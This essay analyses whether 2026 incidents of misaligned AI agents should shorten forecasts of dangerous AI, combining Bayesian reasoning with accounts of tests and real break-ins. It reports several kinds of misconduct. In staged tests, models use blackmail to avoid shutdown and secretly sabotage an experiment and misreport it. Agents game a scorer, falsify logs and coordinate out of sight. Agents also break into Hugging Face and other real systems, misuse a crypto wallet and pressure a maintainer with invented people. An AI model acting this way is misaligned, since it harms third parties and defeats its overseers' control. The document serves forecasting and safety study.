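# Whether evidence of misaligned AI agents should shorten estimates of when dangerous AI arrives

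## What is being forecast, and how evidence changes a forecast

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone. It is a probability distribution over dates, though people usually quote only the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the milestone will have been reached. Forecasters mostly base timelines on measurements of what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving. In 2026 a different kind of evidence accumulated, as AI agents cheated, deceived and broke into real computer systems. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked the company Hugging Face.

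Suppose that, the day before such a break-in, a forecaster expected dangerous AI in 2030. Some people think the forecaster should now say 2028. Others think the break-in exposed a risk that already existed and shouldn't change the date, that it shows very little, or that misaligned agents are a reason to expect dangerous AI later. They disagree partly about the facts. But "dangerous AI" is also ambiguous, and evidence can change a forecast in more than one way, so two people may give opposite answers while agreeing about nearly everything that happened.

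### Agents and misaligned behaviour

An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a computer, with little human input. It is usually built on a large language model, which by itself only produces text. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, describe the scaffold, the extra software that turns the language model into an agent. The scaffold gathers emails, files and web pages into a form the model can read, parses what the model writes, and executes any commands in it. An agent that controls a keyboard and mouse can in principle do anything a remote worker can.

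Misaligned behaviour is action by an AI system that conflicts with what its developer or user intended, excluding failures caused by lack of ability. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction: a model that writes broken code because the task was too hard for it has not misbehaved. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that shows the difference. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and navigated without difficulty to the old spot.

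That example relies on a distinction between capability, what a system can do when it tries, and propensity, what it tends to do when it has the choice. In an example from Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, a model may know how to instruct somebody in making a bioweapon and still refuse, so it has the capability without the propensity. The two are only loosely linked. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) places models on scales from −3 to +3 for traits such as risk aversion, and the experimenters can move the same model along a scale by rewriting its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before any task.

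An AI agent that breaks into a company shows that it is both able and willing to do so, at least in similar circumstances. The absence of a break-in is harder to interpret, because an observer may not know whether the agent was unwilling or unable.

Forecasters might also care about what agents actually do because much earlier work on propensity relied on asking models what they would do. In a questionnaire, researchers might tell a language model that its developer will retire it tomorrow, and ask whether it would copy itself to another machine. An agent really in that position would have to work out from scattered chat messages, emails and file listings that it was about to be retired, and it would have the means to act on that. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that questionnaire answers are a poor guide to how an agent would behave in the real situation, though they call their case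 preliminary and the question open. If they are right, one real break-in should count for more than many reassuring answers.

Bengio and colleagues define a safeguard as a protective measure intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm. Examples include monitoring software and sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments that keep an agent away from the internet.

### The capability date and the danger date

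The phrase "when dangerous AI arrives" can refer to two dates. The capability date is when AI able to cause a stated kind of catastrophe first exists. The danger date is when the risk from actual systems, given their capability, their propensity to do harm and the safeguards around them, reaches a stated level. The capability date can pass without incident if the systems have no such propensity or if the safeguards hold.

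Press coverage tends to confuse the date when AI will reach a given capability with the date when it will become dangerous. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which unchecked development ends with a superintelligence destroying humanity. He later pushed back the scenario's underlying forecast of when AI systems would code autonomously and so speed up their own development. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* presented this as a postponement of that destruction, but eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* pointed out that the revision did not attempt to predict if or when AI might destroy humanity.

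Such dates can be years apart. In *My AI Opinions*, the essayist Scott Alexander makes a similar distinction for the economy, between when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and when it does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. That gap is about adoption and regulation, not harm, so the numbers do not carry over to forecasts of harm, but anyone who mistook the first date for the second could easily be wrong by a decade.

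To be much use, the danger date has to come before the day of the catastrophe. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argues that the date to plan around is the point of no return, when people trying to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it by much, and that this could fall years before the usual milestones. In one example, a superhuman system is still contained, but nobody knows how to align it and rival developers are about to build and release their own, so it is already too late even though no AI has taken over. Kokotajlo allows that people might lose their influence gradually over several years. This is one reason to define the danger date by a level of risk, which a forecaster can choose and state, rather than by an event.

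A forecast also needs to state which catastrophe it means. A common choice is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and control is hard or impossible to regain. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, found no consensus on how to define the term and proposed three grades based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop. "Deviation" covers events that cause some harm but fall short of the economic threshold US agencies use for a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can contain it, perhaps with great difficulty. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. A break-in at one company would normally belong in the lowest grade. If one person says the break-in proves that loss of control has arrived and another says loss of control is ten years off, they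 may have different grades in mind.

### Means, motive and opportunity

Breaking the risk into parts helps show how an incident bears on either date. Delaney and colleagues, in a guide for AI companies reporting on the models they use in-house, use three questions that they credit to METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models. The first is whether the model has the means, which is the technical ability to cause the harm, including the ability to do it covertly. The second is whether it has a motive, meaning that it is inclined to cause harm. The third is whether it has the opportunity to do so undetected, given its permissions and the controls and monitoring around it. Harm requires all three.

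Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young attribute a goal to a system whenever doing so helps predict its behavioural tendencies. That is enough for forecasting, so "motive" need not imply anything about an inner life.

Each question has its own evidence. Capability benchmarks and tests of hacking skill measure means. Evidence about motive comes from "honeypots", test environments in which a model appears to have an unmonitored chance to act against its developer, and from recorded cases of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. Opportunity depends on what access a company gives its agents and how well its monitoring withstands deliberate attacks. Bengio and colleagues list nearly the same factors for loss of control (sufficient capability, harmful propensity and an enabling deployment environment), and they attribute expert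 disagreement about the risk to disagreement about those factors.

Delaney and colleagues observe that a safety argument based on missing means is the most likely to weaken over time, since models keep getting better. In the long run they expect arguments from motive to matter most, because a capable and widely used model may have both the means and the opportunity. The argument from missing means stops holding at the capability date, when a model could do harm if it tried. How soon the danger date follows depends on motive and opportunity.

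A break-in can bear on all of these, and what it changes depends on what the forecaster believed beforehand. If the forecaster was surprised that an agent had the skill, the break-in is evidence about means, and the capability date may need to move. If the forecaster knew about the skill but expected the agent to follow its instructions, the break-in is evidence about motive. If the agent got out of an environment that its developer thought secure, the break-in is partly evidence about opportunity. The evidence can also apply to other models. Delaney and colleagues say that egregious misalignment in one company's model is evidence about how hard alignment is in general, and that other developers should explain why they do not expect the same from theirs.

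AI systems may cause harm without having a motive to. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have acquired, or could acquire, enough access, permissions and capability to cause loss of control once a catalyst occurs. The catalyst could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, and they expect malfunctions to happen occasionally even if alignment is solved. Evidence of good motives would therefore lower the risk without removing it.

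### How much an observation should move a belief

Bayes' rule determines how much a forecast should change in response to evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% probability to "short timelines", the hypothesis that the dangerous capability exists by 2028, and 70% to "long timelines", the hypothesis that it does not. The forecaster then learns that agents have misbehaved. These numbers, and any below without a named source, are invented for illustration.

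What the forecaster needs is the probability of the misbehaviour under each hypothesis. Say it was 0.9 under short timelines and 0.6 under long ones: in a fast world such agents would almost certainly have turned up by now, and in a slow world they probably would have. Then 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 of the forecaster's probability lies on fast worlds with misbehaviour, and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 on slow worlds with misbehaviour. The worlds without misbehaviour drop out. Short timelines now hold 0.27 of the remaining 0.69, which is 39%. Writing S and L for short and long timelines and M for the misbehaviour, the general form is

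P(S | M) = P(M | S) P(S) / [P(M | S) P(S) + P(M | L) P(L)].

If the two probabilities are instead 0.95 and 0.9, the same steps give 0.285 out of 0.915, and the forecast rises from 30% to 31%. The misbehaviour was more probable under short timelines than in the first case, but the forecast barely changes because it was nearly as probable under long ones. The evidence affects the forecast only through the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. It was 1.5 in the first case and about 1.06 in the second. The formula has no term for how alarming the misbehaviour was, so even an appalling incident would raise the forecast by only about one percentage point if it was almost as strongly expected under long timelines as under short ones.

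The forecaster therefore needs to describe the observation precisely. "Some agent somewhere did something its developer did not want" was close to certain on any view of timelines, so it belongs with the second pair of numbers. "An agent escaped a test and broke into another company" is a much narrower event and less probable under either hypothesis. Its ratio could be larger, but it might not be if the break-in depended mainly on somebody leaving a system unsecured. The formula can't settle this, so the forecaster has to judge how surprising this particular event would have been in a world where the dangerous capability is still far away.

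Several incidents are stronger evidence than one if they are independent. Ten independent observations, each with the weak likelihood ratio of 1.06, would together raise a credence of 30% to about 42%. If all ten come from one model with one flaw in its training, they are closer to a single observation reported ten times, and the credence should stay near 31%.

### What silence would have meant

People often don't check how the opposite observation would have changed their forecast. In the first case, the probability that the agents would behave well was 0.1 under short timelines and 0.4 under long ones. If they had behaved well, short timelines would have accounted for 0.03 of the total probability of 0.31, and the forecaster's 30% would have fallen to about 10%. Before the observation, the forecaster therefore had a 69% chance of going up by about nine percentage points and a 31% chance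 of going down by about twenty, so the expected change was zero.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* names this rule and proves it in two lines. The expected probability after seeing the evidence must always equal the probability before. If a forecaster will probably see weak evidence in one direction, there must be a small chance of strong evidence in the other. With the second pair of numbers, good behaviour would have lowered the forecast from 30% to 18%, but the forecaster gave it less than one chance in ten.

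The essay's main example comes from Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of women condemned as witches and in 1631 described how the courts reasoned. The courts treated both an evil life and a good one as proof of guilt, since witches were said to take care to look virtuous. A forecaster makes the same mistake by treating misbehaving agents as a sign that danger is near and well-behaved agents as a sign that they have learnt to hide it. Agents may indeed hide misalignment, which makes good behaviour weaker evidence of safety, but good and bad behaviour can't both be evidence of danger. If misbehaviour should shorten timelines, then no observed misbehaviour in 2026 should have lengthened them.

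If a hypothesis implies that an event is rare, not seeing the event is very weak evidence against the hypothesis. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Scott Alexander compares two theories about how Russia would respond to new Western weapons for Ukraine. In one, each new type of weapon carries a 2% chance of a tactical nuclear strike, and in the other there is no chance. If the two theories start at even odds and three new types are sent without a strike, the probability of the first theory falls only from 50% to 48.5%.

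The rule also limits how much more worried a person can expect to become. In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith, a researcher on AI risk, points out that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their credence in something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will go up tenfold. If a credence of p had a chance x of reaching 2p, that possibility alone would contribute 2px to the expected future credence. Since the expected future credence has to equal p, x can be at most one half. A forecaster who was sure in 2025 that agents would soon misbehave, and sure that this would shorten their timeline, should have shortened it in 2025.

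### Risk as a product

So far the evidence has worked on beliefs about capability. To get from there to a danger date takes a second quantity. Let F(t) be the chance that the dangerous capability exists by date t, and let q be the chance that a system with that capability is in fact dangerous, once its propensities and the safeguards around it are taken into account. Then

risk by date t = q × F(t).

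Suppose F is 30% by 2028 and 60% by 2030, and the forecaster begins with q = 0.4. That figure might be the product of a 0.8 chance that such a system has a harmful tendency and a 0.5 chance that the safeguards fail. If agents then break out of a supposedly secure environment and the forecaster decides that safeguards are certain to fail, q rises to 0.8.

| | By 2028 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| F, the chance that the capability exists | 30% | 60% |
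| Risk with q = 0.4 | 12% | 24% |
| Risk with q = 0.8 | 24% | 48% |

If the danger date is the year when risk reaches 24%, it has moved from 2030 to 2028. The row for F has not changed, because the forecaster's opinion about how fast AI is advancing is the same as before. The forecaster could therefore truthfully answer the opening question with either "yes, 2028" or "no, my timelines are the same".

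A danger date can even fall before the median capability date. With q = 0.8, the risk reaches 24% in 2028, when the capability probably won't exist yet. This is possible because both dates summarise probabilities, and a risk can justify precautions even when the harm is unlikely.

Joe Carlsmith used a calculation of this shape in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) still presents the argument behind it as a leading formulation. The first premise is that by 2070 people will be able, and able to afford, to build systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power (hacking, research, strategy and so on), that make plans, and that understand what power over people would get them. Carlsmith gave this 65%. Five conditional premises follow:

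- There are strong incentives to build such systems (80%).
- Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
- Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
- This grows into the permanent disempowerment of humanity (40%).
- That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%.

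In the notation above, F(2070) is 65% and the other five premises multiply to a q of about 8%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the overall estimate to more than 10%. Shorter timelines could not have accounted for the whole rise, because with the other premises unchanged, even certainty that the systems would arrive by 2070 would have raised the estimate only to about 8%. Carlsmith asked readers to hold the particular figures "very lightly" and found that low-end and high-end inputs gave anything from about 1% to about 40%.

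The multiplication relies on two independence assumptions, either of which could be false. The first is that q is the same whenever the capability arrives. The second is that evidence about q is not evidence about F.

If AI arrives early, developers will have had less time to work on alignment and safeguards, so q may be higher for early dates. Suppose q is 0.8 if the capability arrives by 2028 and 0.4 if it arrives in the two years after. With a 30% chance of arrival in each period, the risk by 2030 is 0.8 × 30% + 0.4 × 30% = 36%, compared with 24% when q was a constant 0.4. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* warns that people may underestimate this kind of correlation between premises because they find it hard to imagine properly that the earlier ones have come true.

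The second half fails whenever one event is evidence about both factors, as an agent breaking into a company plausibly is. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models under pressure will use tools they should not, offers some support for treating the factors separately. It found that general capability was "largely decoupled" from safety propensity, so more capable models were not generally safer. But the result covers only models that existed at the time, and the paper itself calls for tracking how propensity changes between model generations. A lack of correlation among 2025 models is weak evidence that the factors will be independent in future models.

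Carlsmith notes that someone who sees a small risk conditional on something likely can reasonably expect to grow more worried before growing less so. The product also shows why this doesn't break the conservation rule. Suppose F is 80% by some date and q is 10%, for a risk of 8%. In four cases out of five, the capability arrives and the risk rises to 10%, though the systems will probably turn out to be harmless. In the fifth case, the capability doesn't arrive by that date and the risk falls to zero, so the average across all five is still 8%.

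The Bayesian update can now be converted into a change in the forecast date. Suppose q stays at 0.4 and the misbehaviour raises the chance of the capability by 2028 from 30% to 39%. If the remaining probability is spread over later dates in the same proportions as before, F(2030) becomes 65%. Assuming that F rises evenly between 2028 and 2030, the date at which the risk reaches 24% moves about five months earlier. With the weaker evidence, whose likelihoods were 0.95 and 0.9, it moves about two weeks earlier.

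To bring the forecast forward by the full two years in this way, from 2030 to 2028, the forecaster would need to put 60% on short timelines, which takes a likelihood ratio of 3.5. Since no probability can exceed 1, the misbehaviour must then have had a probability below 0.29 under long timelines. A forecaster who gave it an even chance under long timelines could not make this shift, even if it was certain under short ones. Doubling q is enough by itself to bring the forecast forward by two years.

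### When the dangerous level is lower than it seemed

An incident can also change a forecaster's estimate of how capable an AI must be to cause a catastrophe. For example, a forecaster might assume that only an agent able to work unaided for a month could do serious damage, and then see a much weaker agent do it.

If capability doubles every d months, it follows the curve C(t) = C₀ × 2^(t/d), where C₀ is today's level and t is in months. It reaches a dangerous level D when t = d × log₂(D/C₀). Replace D with D/k, a level lower by a factor of k, and the date comes forward by

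d × log₂(k) months.

With a doubling time of four months, halving the estimated dangerous level moves the forecast four months earlier, and cutting it to an eighth moves the forecast twelve months earlier. Each further halving moves the date by only one more doubling time, so even a drastic change in the estimated level changes the date modestly. Moving the forecast from 2030 to 2028 this way would take six halvings, which means the dangerous level would have to be 64 times lower than the forecaster had thought.

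Four months is a realistic doubling time for one widely used measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's January update (2026) described its original trend as a doubling around every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Progress since then has been faster. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), METR's current fit for the period after 2023 is a doubling about every 129 days (95% interval 104 to 158). According to another analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, the January update implies roughly tenfold growth a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with 3.3-fold growth a year before.

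The speed-up shortens the time between reaching a low threshold and reaching a high one. At the old doubling time of seven months, halving the dangerous level moved the forecast date seven months earlier, and the two-year shift needed a level only about 11 times lower. A forecaster who already expects very rapid progress therefore has less reason to change the date if the threshold turns out to be lower.

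The formula's answer is only as reliable as the trend curve and the scale used to measure capability. METR cautions that its trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks go into the test. As of the January update, it had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and used estimates for the rest. It is also not obvious that any single scale tracks the ability to cause a catastrophe. An agent's time horizon on software tasks might double without the agent getting any better at staying hidden. If so, D is not a point on that curve, and the formula's answer in months means less than it seems to.

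The same break-in can affect more than one of these calculations. A forecaster who concludes that company defences are weaker than they look might lower the dangerous level, because a weaker agent could get through, or raise q, because safeguards are more likely to fail. Making both changes in full would count the break-in twice, which is an easy mistake to make.

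## What misaligned agents have done in tests and in the world

All of these calculations depend on knowing exactly what agents did and how many chances they had to do it. The older evidence comes from staged tests, in which researchers place a model in an invented situation and record what it does. In 2026 agents also broke into the systems of real organisations, mostly during evaluations whose designers had not intended this.

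### Staged tests

In *Agentic Misalignment: How LLMs Could Be Insider Threats* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers simulated jobs, then put obstacles in the way of their goals. In one scenario, a model about to be shut down could blackmail a user to prevent it. According to the researchers' summary, reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models that would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes resorted to blackmail or helped with corporate espionage when their goals required it. In extreme scenarios, they took actions that could have led to a death. The researchers attributed this behavior to deliberate reasoning rather than confusion. They knew of no such case in real use at the time.

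Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour on the original blackmail tests. Their follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, used new scenarios. In one, a model working as a research agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on its own internal states. The project lead has overruled it and restricted its right to post. In the clearest transcript, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that open resistance would fail. It secretly altered the run so the experiment had no effect, reported that everything had gone normally, and admitted the change only when the project lead asked direct questions.

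The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, acted covertly once. The other ten models never acted covertly in their 200 runs, though many openly overrode the project lead. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, did so in 13 of its 20 runs.

With only 20 runs per model, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 11 covert cases are compatible with a true rate between about 34% and 74% (the 95% Wilson interval), and a model with no covert cases could still have a true rate as high as 16%. The rates also don't estimate how often agents misbehave in general, because Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures and adjusted this scenario against particular models, including Gemini, until they found some. Gemini remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It covertly sabotaged the experiment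 in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, but there were too few runs to show whether the suspicion made a difference.

The same model can behave differently from one run to the next. In another scenario, a fictional founder closing a company tries to hide a $35,000 payment from the investors. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sent out misleading figures and deleted the line that recorded the payment. In another, it refused to send the figures. In a third, it sent them, found stronger evidence of fraud, and warned the investors after the founder told it to stop.

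METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases of misbehaviour that turned up outside tests designed to provoke it. METR found more than 100 task solutions that it judged to be cheating. It also lists 24 incidents from public documents, most of which it believes happened during real use, and two that companies shared anonymously. Of the public incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, which the company publishes to describe its new models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. This split probably reflects which companies publish incidents at least as much as whose agents misbehave.

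### The Hugging Face incident

The fullest accounts of the July attack on Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, appeared on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises a longer technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, learnt in six days on OpenAI's premises.

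OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures hacking skill. In each task, an agent receives a piece of software with a specified flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve hidden data called a flag. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible, because the specified flaw does not give access to the flag. OpenAI measured the problem differently, by counting the tasks that none of its models had ever answered correctly before the incident. There were 198 of these out of 898, and they made up 93% of the tasks that the agents went on to discuss with each other.

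From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on the benchmark, some with budgets large enough to run for days. It intended to keep them isolated from the internet and each other, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

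On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found a way to leave messages on an internal service the agents shared, and asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had taken part and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. They were at most about 6% of the agents OpenAI had started.

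The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But some had read the research paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag and fail any agent that had cheated. Over the next day and a half, most of the activity on the message board was aimed at finding a general way to fool the scorer. This work led the agents to attack Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer operated. OpenAI's scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so an agent could have received full marks by submitting the flag it already had, and the attack did not improve any agent's score.

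The agents also evaded supervision and tampered with records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained falsified entries. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' written reasoning about this was always about deceiving the automated scorer, never people.

Some agents helped others at the expense of their own task. Some experiments on the scorer would probably ruin the task of any agent that ran them. A few agents looked for others that had little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. Several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs while sending back useful information. It isn't clear how much this behaviour shows, because OpenAI had trained some of its models to divide work among several agents, and it believes the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation of that training. Some agents also cooperated badly, ignoring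 requests to pause and blocking each other's work.

On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials left exposed on the internet. By the following afternoon agents were running their own commands on the company's servers. An agent was unlikely to find the message board, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on it during this period quickly joined the attack. About 700 agents took part overall.

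Many of the agents that joined the attack had noted in their reasoning that it was unethical or outside their task. One held back for this reason, but continued after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Some agents read the board and declined to take part, and a few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data.

### Damage and detection

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also downloaded four private code repositories, obtained production credentials and read a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the intruders altered public models or datasets. The company had to rebuild the affected servers and replace credentials.

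Between 13 and 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that they could read 956 stored secrets there, such as passwords and keys. In one of the intrusions on 19 July, a different unreleased model used material that the earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI found no effect on customer data or its products.

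OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. Agents had been leaving each other messages during training since May, and in late May an internal team noticed one doing so and saw others reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' activity disabled the internal service they were using. OpenAI repaired it, accidentally erasing the messages, and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The managers responsible for the response still did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

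Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but it did not know whose system it was. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The next day, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connected the two events. This was nine days after the agents had first run commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI already used AI models to monitor agents' written reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these evaluations. It estimates that its current version of that monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

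After the incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model attacks infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI found that the attack rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public version of ChatGPT. It also found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had reinforced it.

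### What the outside investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and estimate that these cover a little over 90% of what agents did on the message board between 7 and 13 July. They could not run the research model themselves. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from their text, but they say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

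The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They spent about $400,000 in free computing credit from OpenAI on this. They caught the model making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They saw no sign that it had lied to them but were not confident they would have noticed. The counts of agents and messages are probably sound, since they rest largely on records the investigators could check against each other. Statements about what the agents were trying to do depend more on the model's summaries.

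Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded some of the questions that matter most to a forecaster: whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training.

### Break-ins during other evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, a model broke into the systems of a real organisation. Anthropic counted three incidents because the model attacked the same company in four of the six runs. In all of them Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor Irregular had left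 the connection open.

Claude Opus 4.7 caused the most serious damage when it attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data and continued after identifying the company as real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials collected there to get further into the company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it identified the target as real.

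In July Anthropic judged these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had treated the real internet as part of a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September. By then it had found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking, found no other case as severe.

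Anthropic changed its mind partly because of an experiment in which its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the original transcript, after editing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it attacked about as readily as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown single pieces of the original evidence without the preceding task, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reading the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. When the researchers reran the research model in the same way, it continued the attack in most of the reruns, which makes its original decision to stop look less reassuring.

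In all four incidents, Claude worked alone on the task it was given. Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents or hide evidence, which differs considerably from what happened at OpenAI.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of its own in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. This time the testers had opened the internet connection on purpose. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs.

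In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no harm but said it had been narrowly avoided in several cases. An error in some of the prompts had led agents to believe that the exercise had no legitimate solution, though agents also misbehaved in runs without that error. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents picked up accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left in public, so the ten runs are not independent observations.

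How often models misbehave depends greatly on which circumstances are counted. Anthropic's original search of 141,006 runs, by Mythos 5 and other models, found one in which Mythos 5 misbehaved. At AISI, the model misbehaved in about 21% of its runs when it had a hard task and open internet access. In a simulated exercise that Anthropic built with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so about 30% of the time, and only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated. The low rate in Anthropic's search mostly reflects how rarely a model had both a hard task and an open connection, so it is a poor guide to what a model does when it has both.

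Meta has also reported that one of its models hacked a real system during testing. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Meta blamed the contractor Irregular for wrongly allowing the model onto the internet, and Anthropic traced its first three incidents to the same misconfiguration. The cases at the two companies are separate evidence about how their models behave, but they largely count as one piece of evidence about how often agents get an opportunity to do damage, because they stem from the same contractor's mistake.

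### Published cases without a known denominator

OpenAI now publishes reports of misbehaviour by its agents. It released six in September, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October the total was 19 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The earliest incident dates from January and the latest from 6 October, but most happened in May or June and came to light months later.

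In one case from June, an agent got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds, after questioning several times in its reasoning whether this was ethical. In another, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and made a payment from it, reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". In the October case, a model that OpenAI was using to grade other models' work tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

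The nineteen incidents can't be converted into a rate, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many runs the company searched or how thoroughly. The count would also be higher under a stricter disclosure rule. Researchers found that OpenAI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language wiki about coding, beginning in mid-May. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that the company had known about this incident and chosen not to announce it because it resembled others it had already shared. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents' activity had reached 12 more websites. Records linked to Vanderbilt University showed tens of thousands of requests for a single news page, and the agents had left one user's access key in a publicly readable log.

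Almost all of these cases occurred while a company or institute was training or testing a model. Lynch and colleagues mention an exception involving an agent running on OpenClaw, a program that gives agents broad permissions for personal use. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, rejected the agent's contribution, and the agent published a personal attack on the volunteer to force a change of mind. The harm was small compared with a break-in, but the target was a member of the public, and nobody had switched off safeguards to measure the agent's hacking skill.

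The table sets out the main cases, with the number of opportunities wherever a source gives one.

| Setting | Model | Behaviour | Frequency | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staged tests, 2025 | 16 models from several developers | Blackmail, help with corporate espionage | Some runs of scenarios designed to create a conflict | None; simulated |
| Staged research sabotage, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Secretly altering an experiment | 11 of 20 runs | None; simulated |
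| Same scenario | 11 other models | Covert interference | 1 of 220 runs | None; simulated |
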